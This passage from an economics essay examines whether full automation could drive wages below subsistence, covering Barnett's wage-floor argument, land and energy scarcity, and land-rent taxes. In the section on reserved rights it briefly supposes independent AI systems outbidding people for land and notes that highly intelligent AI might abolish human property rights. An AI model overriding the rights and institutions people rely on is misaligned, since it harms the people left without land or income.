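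People benefit at first, because AI systems raise output and mostly compete for materials such as silicon, which few people want for themselves. As the systems multiply, they bid up the prices of land and energy until people can afford less and less of either. Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population might decline without famine, because a growing number of people would decide they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

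Much depends on whether people own the machines. Machines that people own also use land and energy and can lower wages, but their earnings go to their owners, who can spend them on food and housing. In the Malthusian race, AI systems keep their earnings and spend them on more energy and hardware. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people could still enforce their ownership of AI systems that are only somewhat more intelligent than they are, for example by threatening to switch off the computers.

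### Barnett's argument about the wage floor

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay published by the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) makes a related argument about wages that does not require independent AI systems. He assumes AI can replace people in every kind of work and adds three premises.

Barnett begins with the premise that technology cannot improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore slow at some point, although he believes we are still far from the limits.

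He next assumes that some essential inputs, such as land and energy, will stay scarce. Adding more machines then lowers wages, as in the models with decreasing returns. Better technology can offset this for a long time, but not once it has nearly stopped improving.

The last premise concerns the floor under wages. Without machines that can do human work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people die or have fewer children, labor becomes scarcer and wages recover. Clark (2005) found in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* that English real wages had no long-run trend before 1800, which fits this mechanism. If machines can do the same work, their number can keep growing after human wages fall below subsistence. The floor then becomes the cost of a machine worker, which Barnett expects to be lower than human subsistence because machines do not tire or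 lose concentration.

He describes this cost as mainly energy, but it also includes building and replacing the machine and paying a return to the people who financed it. Suppose feeding and housing a person takes ten plots of land, while a machine that does the same work needs one. Competition between machines lowers the wage to the rent of one plot, which covers only a tenth of what a person needs. This is true whether a plot rents for $10 or $10,000, so cheaper land would not help unless people's needs also fell relative to the machine's.

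Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He did not derive these odds from a model. They take into account laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government.

The 20-year estimate depends mostly on the possibility that companies will multiply AI workers much faster than railways, factories and other equipment, leaving each worker with less to work with. It cannot depend on the limits of technology, which Barnett considers distant. But investors can eventually build more equipment, and AI may help them do it quickly. Barnett himself thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years after AI can do every job. The 100-year estimate depends on how soon AI-driven research would use up the remaining improvements in technology, which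 the 30,000-year calculation cannot settle.

### Comparative advantage and the horse

A common reply, based on the same theory of trade as Jones's shoemaker example, is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things to do it than someone else would.

Suppose a machine can bake 20 loaves or write 100 pages of code in an hour, while a person can bake two loaves or write one page. The machine gives up five pages of code for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only half a page, so the person should bake. Now suppose anyone can get more machines for $1 an hour, all costs included. Machine labor then costs 5 cents a loaf, so nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents for an hour of baking.

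The person still gains from trade, because those 10 cents buy ten pages of machine-written code and the person could write only one in an hour. But 10 cents may not buy lunch. Comparative advantage determines which job the person does, while the cost of machines limits the pay. If machines were scarce, an hour of machine time could be worth much more than $1, and the baker could earn more too. Barnett argues that comparative advantage is consistent with any wage, however low.

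Horses presumably kept some comparative advantage after engines arrived, yet most lost their work and their population collapsed. Tabarrok explains in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that engines made food and transport so cheap that a horse's output was no longer worth the cost of its upkeep. He still expects people to do better than horses did.

Tabarrok argues that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI's advantage over people varies widely from task to task. He also notes that even high-skilled and low-skilled workers are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2, and concludes that AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for people. If the elasticity between people and AI were also about 2, wages could rise with output even if land were scarce.

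But horses had abilities that engines lacked. They could find their own food, heal from injuries, reproduce and follow a road with little guidance. Engines replaced them anyway, because manufacturers could supply engines cheaply and in almost any number. Similarly, the limit on the baker's pay still holds if machines are better at some tasks than others, as long as they can do every task at some cost. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between groups of workers come from labor markets in which employers cannot manufacture more of either group.

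Tabarrok also argues that people can use new technology and equipment. A farmer became more productive by driving a tractor, which a horse could not do. This is a good reason to expect wages to rise while machines still need people, but a weaker one under full automation, when a machine can also drive the tractor.

The clearest difference between people and horses is that people own property and buy things. Tabarrok expects the owners of AI to spend part of their gains on human services and handmade goods, whereas the gains from engines were mostly spent on things horses could not provide. The owners' spending would support wages if it went to human work, but not if it went to land. He accepts that his argument could fail if AI produced something that people could not make, that competition did not make cheap and that absorbed much of everyone's income. It could also fail if fairly expensive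 robots replaced many workers without adding much to growth.

### Low wages and human welfare

A critic of Barnett's essay objected that its repeated references to workers who cannot afford food suggest mass starvation, even though the essay analyzes wages, not welfare. Barnett states this limit near the beginning and at the end. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government support or charity even if their wages were too low to survive on.

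The same critic asked why the essay treats AI as extra labor when earlier machines were capital and raised wages. Those machines, such as power looms, still needed operators, but Barnett assumes AI that can also do the operators' jobs.

The critic also found it absurd to worry about wages in a world where technology had reached its physical limits and could meet every need. Such a world could produce enough for everyone, but people would still need a claim on the output. Barnett warns that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and they could not then count on earning a living.

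## How scarce land and energy are, and who owns them

Land and energy can hold wages down only if the economy comes close to running short of them, and it now seems far from that point. Owners of natural resources receive a small part of all income, and people use a tiny fraction of the energy that reaches the earth. This is a good reply to the objection while the economy grows at ordinary rates, but a weaker one if AI makes growth many times faster.

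### What the natural-resource share measures

Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent and see no appreciable rise. They cite Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024), which covers, among other things, how a larger population spreads limited resources more thinly. Trammell writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the share was much higher in the distant past.

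In a competitive market, an input's share of income measures how much output depends on it. If land earns 5 percent of income, losing 1 percent of the land lowers output by about 0.05 percent. This is why Trammell thinks natural resources are only a weak drag on wages for now.

The inference holds for small changes, but whether it holds for large ones depends on how easily firms can replace land with other inputs. Suppose land earns 5 percent of output today, machines are perfect substitutes for people, and every input except land grows a hundredfold while technology stays the same. The table shows what happens at three elasticities of substitution between land and all other inputs.

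| Elasticity | Land's share after a tenfold increase | Land's share after a hundredfold increase | Wage after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 21% lower |
| 0.8 | 9% | 14% | 40% lower |
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% | 97% lower |

All three economies look the same at the start. But with an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its original level, no matter how many machines people build.

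The historical record fits the higher elasticities better. Land's share fell over two centuries of investment, when it should have risen if land were very hard to replace and nobody had learned to use it better. But we can't tell from this record how much of the fall came from easy substitution and how much from inventions that save land, such as better crops. Both help wages, but inventions take time, and faster growth leaves less of it. An economy takes about 156 years to expand a hundredfold if it grows by 3 percent a year, but only about 18 if it grows by 30 percent.

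Trammell himself expects the share to rise eventually. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, he writes that it will presumably reach 100 percent if people approach the limits of technology and fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, although it may stay low for a long time first. He therefore disagrees with the pessimists mainly about timing.

### How long the sunlight would last

Trammell and Korinek report that sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as the world uses it. Steady growth in energy use would close that gap surprisingly fast.

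Long before then, solar panels would compete with farms for space. Panels that converted a fifth of the light and covered a tenth of the earth's surface, an area equal to about a third of its land, would supply roughly 100 times the energy people use now. The next table gives the years until energy use reaches each level.

| Annual growth in energy use | 100 times current use | All sunlight at the surface |
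|---|---|---|
| 3% | 156 | 288 |
| 10% | 48 | 89 |
| 30% | 18 | 32 |

These dates depend little on the estimate of current energy use. Korinek and Stiglitz put current use at about 0.1 percent of the solar energy the earth receives, five times the figure used above. Starting from their estimate brings the last date forward by only 54 years at 3 percent growth and by six years at 30 percent.

But energy use need not grow as fast as output. If output grew by 30 percent a year and the energy used per unit of output fell by 10 percent a year, energy use would grow by 17 percent a year and match the sunlight after about 54 years. Efficiency gains of that size cannot continue forever, but they could last for decades. Solar panels can also float at sea, and nuclear plants need little land. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI might lift one resource limit after another, much as earlier inventions seem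 to have lifted the limits on fossil fuels, and that people or machines could eventually collect energy beyond the earth.

So physical limits on energy are unlikely to cause wages to fall in the next decade or two. They could matter within a lifetime, but only if an economy first grows far faster than any has sustained.

### Shortages that investment can end

Workers can face high prices long before natural resources run out, because factories take time to build and laws limit what people may build. Slow permits can keep even reproducible inputs scarce for a long time. Barnett points out that doubling the American railroad network would require extensive planning and slow permitting, whereas the world's computing capacity routinely doubles every few years.

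| Input | What makes it scarce | What could end the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Too few factories | Investment |
| Electricity | Too few power plants and transmission lines, and slow permits | Investment, as fast as permits allow |
| Rare-earth metals | Too few mines and refineries | Exploration, mining and cheap energy |
| Homes in popular cities | Building rules and demand for central locations | Denser building, where the law allows it |
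| The earth's surface | Physical limits | Only methods that use less of it |

Shortages in the first three rows can raise the cost of living for a while. For example, if data centers' demand for electricity grows faster than utilities can add capacity, households pay more too. Such shortages should end unless demand keeps growing faster than new supply can be built.

The distinction between physical and legal scarcity matters most for housing. The median American house costs $411,000, which by Trammell's calculation would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land as such is cheap, and most of a typical house's value comes from the building or, in a city, from being close to other people. The resource share of less than 5 percent leaves out most of the value of being close to other people. Trammell notes in a footnote that the share is much higher if it includes urban land. A small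 resource share is therefore weak evidence that workers' housing will be cheap.

Better machines may not lower home prices if the law fixes the number of homes. Suppose a city permits 1,000 homes and the thousandth-highest bidder will pay $400,000. Construction costs $250,000, so a plot sells for $150,000. Robots then cut the construction cost to $50,000. The city still has 1,000 homes and the same buyers, so a home still sells for $400,000, but the price of a plot rises to $350,000 and the landowner receives the whole $200,000 saving. Changing the law to allow many apartments on each plot could end the shortage. Builders would then compete for buyers, and most of the saving would reach residents.

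Full automation might also weaken demand for central land. People who no longer depend on a job would not have to live near one, and some would move to cheaper land. Trammell expects closeness to other people to become a less important source of value. But many people would still stay where they are to be near family, friends and hospitals, and during the transition, workers who need a paycheck would have to live within commuting distance of their jobs.

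### Who receives the rent

High rent lowers real wages, but every payment for scarce land is income for its owner. A worker who owns a home outright is partly protected from expensive housing, unlike a tenant with the same wage.

Property is very unequally distributed. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets. Real estate, typically the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest 50 percent. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the public stock held by American households, and the bottom half own 1 percent.

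Land is therefore one of the few scarce inputs that many ordinary people already own, at least in small amounts. Trammell doubts that this will make them rich. A modest suburban house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy, and he does not expect the very rich to want one. He thinks the largest gains will go to shareholders, especially investors in private AI companies. Even so, homeowners don't have to outbid anyone for a place to live, whatever happens to house prices.

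The same problem exists between countries. American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there, so a few resource-rich countries may continue to catch up with the richest ones. But Trammell notes that the developing world's natural resources are largely foreign-owned, including about 50 percent of South Africa's. A country whose workers lose wages may therefore have no claim on the rent that replaces those wages.

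### Compensating workers from land rent

Korinek and Stiglitz propose a tax on land rent that could more than make up for lower wages. According to their Observation 4, the tax can turn technology that replaces workers into a Pareto improvement, meaning some people gain and nobody loses.

In the earlier example, an invention raised output from 100 to 105, but wages fell from 45 to 40 while rent doubled from 10 to 20. If the government takes 7.5 from the landowners and gives it to the workers, workers end up with 47.5 and landowners with 12.5, so both groups have more than before the invention. Unlike a tax on land, a tax on robots could reduce total output, because investors could respond by building fewer robots.

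A tax on land rent can raise a lot of revenue even when land's share of output is small, if output grows enough. In the first row of the table of elasticities, land always earns 5 percent of output. If output starts at 100 and people do all the work, they earn 95. After the hundredfold increase, output is about 7,940, wages total about 75 and land rent is about 397. A 5 percent tax on that rent, paid out to people, would replace the lost wages. Taxing all of it would raise their income to about 472, or about five times what they earned at first.

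In the third row, wages fall almost to zero, but rent grows to about 14 times total original output. Rent, which could be taxed to support workers, is largest in the cases where they most need that support.

But a land tax cannot make incomes equal. In the example with a 5 percent share, the owners of machines would still receive about 7,470, before the cost of replacing the machines. Trammell notes that a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than the resources earn, because nobody would want to own an acre if the annual tax exceeded the most a tenant would pay. He therefore considers such taxes useful but insufficient for limiting inequality, and favors progressive taxes on capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, similarly rank taxes on computing hardware and robots above taxes on land and energy, because they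 expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of that capital. But their model includes neither land nor energy, so it cannot show what happens if one of these becomes the bottleneck.

### What to tax, and how heavily

The case for taxing land goes back at least to the American writer Henry George in 1879. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) observe in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that economists have long agreed with much of it, yet governments tax pure land rent far less than theory recommends. They attribute this to politics and the difficulty of measuring rent. For instance, a farm's land and irrigation system sell for a single price, and a tax that also fell on the irrigation system would discourage farmers from building one.

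Better measurement has had little value so far because capital of all kinds earns only about a third of income. Korinek and Lockwood expect better measurement to become more valuable as labor's share of income falls. Besides land, they suggest taxing the rent from radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and perhaps datasets that nobody can replicate. Such a tax could do harm if the supply of an input only looks fixed. Known rare-earth deposits are limited, but a heavy tax could stop companies from searching for more.

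Their model has no labor and produces output from ordinary capital and a fixed factor. In it, a government that cannot tax consumption as much as it would like should tax the fixed factor until

Cov(*u*′(*c*), *f*) = 0

where *f* is how much of the factor a person owns and *u*′(*c*) is how much that person would value a little more consumption. Poor people value it more, so the covariance is negative as long as landowners are richer than everyone else. The government should keep raising the tax until owning more land no longer goes with being better off.

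A consumption tax also taxes this rent indirectly. At a rate of 100 percent, people who live on land rent can buy half as much as before, as if the government had taken half their rent. A consumption tax of τ works like a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on rent, combined with a one-time tax on existing capital. A government that cannot separate land from buildings could therefore still tax the owners of both when they spend, without discouraging saving. But tenants also pay the tax when they buy food, so it helps them only if they get back more than they pay.

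Growiec and colleagues point out that an energy tax is easier to collect because utilities already meter electricity. But it is a poor substitute for a land tax, because it discourages investors from building more power plants. It would also raise household bills unless the government exempted a basic amount.

### Reserved rights to land and energy

Taxes and transfers depend on a government that keeps paying. Korinek and Stiglitz propose a more direct protection for people in a Malthusian race with independent AI systems. People already own some land and other scarce inputs. If the law barred people from transferring these to AI systems, they could keep using them however high the price rose. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result a human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI.

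The prohibition on sales is necessary because people would be tempted to sell. AI systems might be more patient than people and earn more from each acre, so they could offer more than any human buyer. A seller could live well for years and leave their children nothing. Energy needs a different rule because it is used up. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest permanent rights to a regular supply, or an income that the government adjusts as prices change.

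The adjustment is essential because a fixed payment of $1,000 a month buys less housing as land becomes more expensive. An equal share of all land rent always buys the use of an equal share of the land. This would protect the subsistence basket better than a payment tied to average prices, because average prices might fall while rents rose. It would also let people move, whereas a ban on selling land would make moving difficult and do nothing for people who own no land when the ban begins.

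All of this assumes that property rights survive. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that highly intelligent AI systems might abolish the rights that were supposed to protect people.

### Whether people could trade among themselves

Some people doubt that wages could ever fall so low, because human workers could ignore the machines. Farmers, builders, barbers and doctors support each other today by exchanging their work, and they could presumably continue even if machines left them no jobs or customers elsewhere.

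They could do so only if they kept enough land and energy. In the last section's example, a person needed ten plots to live but earned only enough to rent one. Someone who owns nine plots can still live, because their wage covers the rent on the tenth. Someone who owns none must rent all ten but can afford only one, and cannot get the other nine by trading with equally poor neighbors.

Even a community with plenty of land might not protect all its members. Suppose its farmers own the fields and its barbers own nothing. The farmers could rent out the fields for machines to use, for more than the harvest was worth, then buy cheaper food elsewhere and have a machine cut their hair. They would be richer, and the community's total income would rise. The barbers would lose their customers but still need to eat. They could keep their old standard of living only if the farmers chose to keep paying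 them, or if the barbers owned some of the fields.
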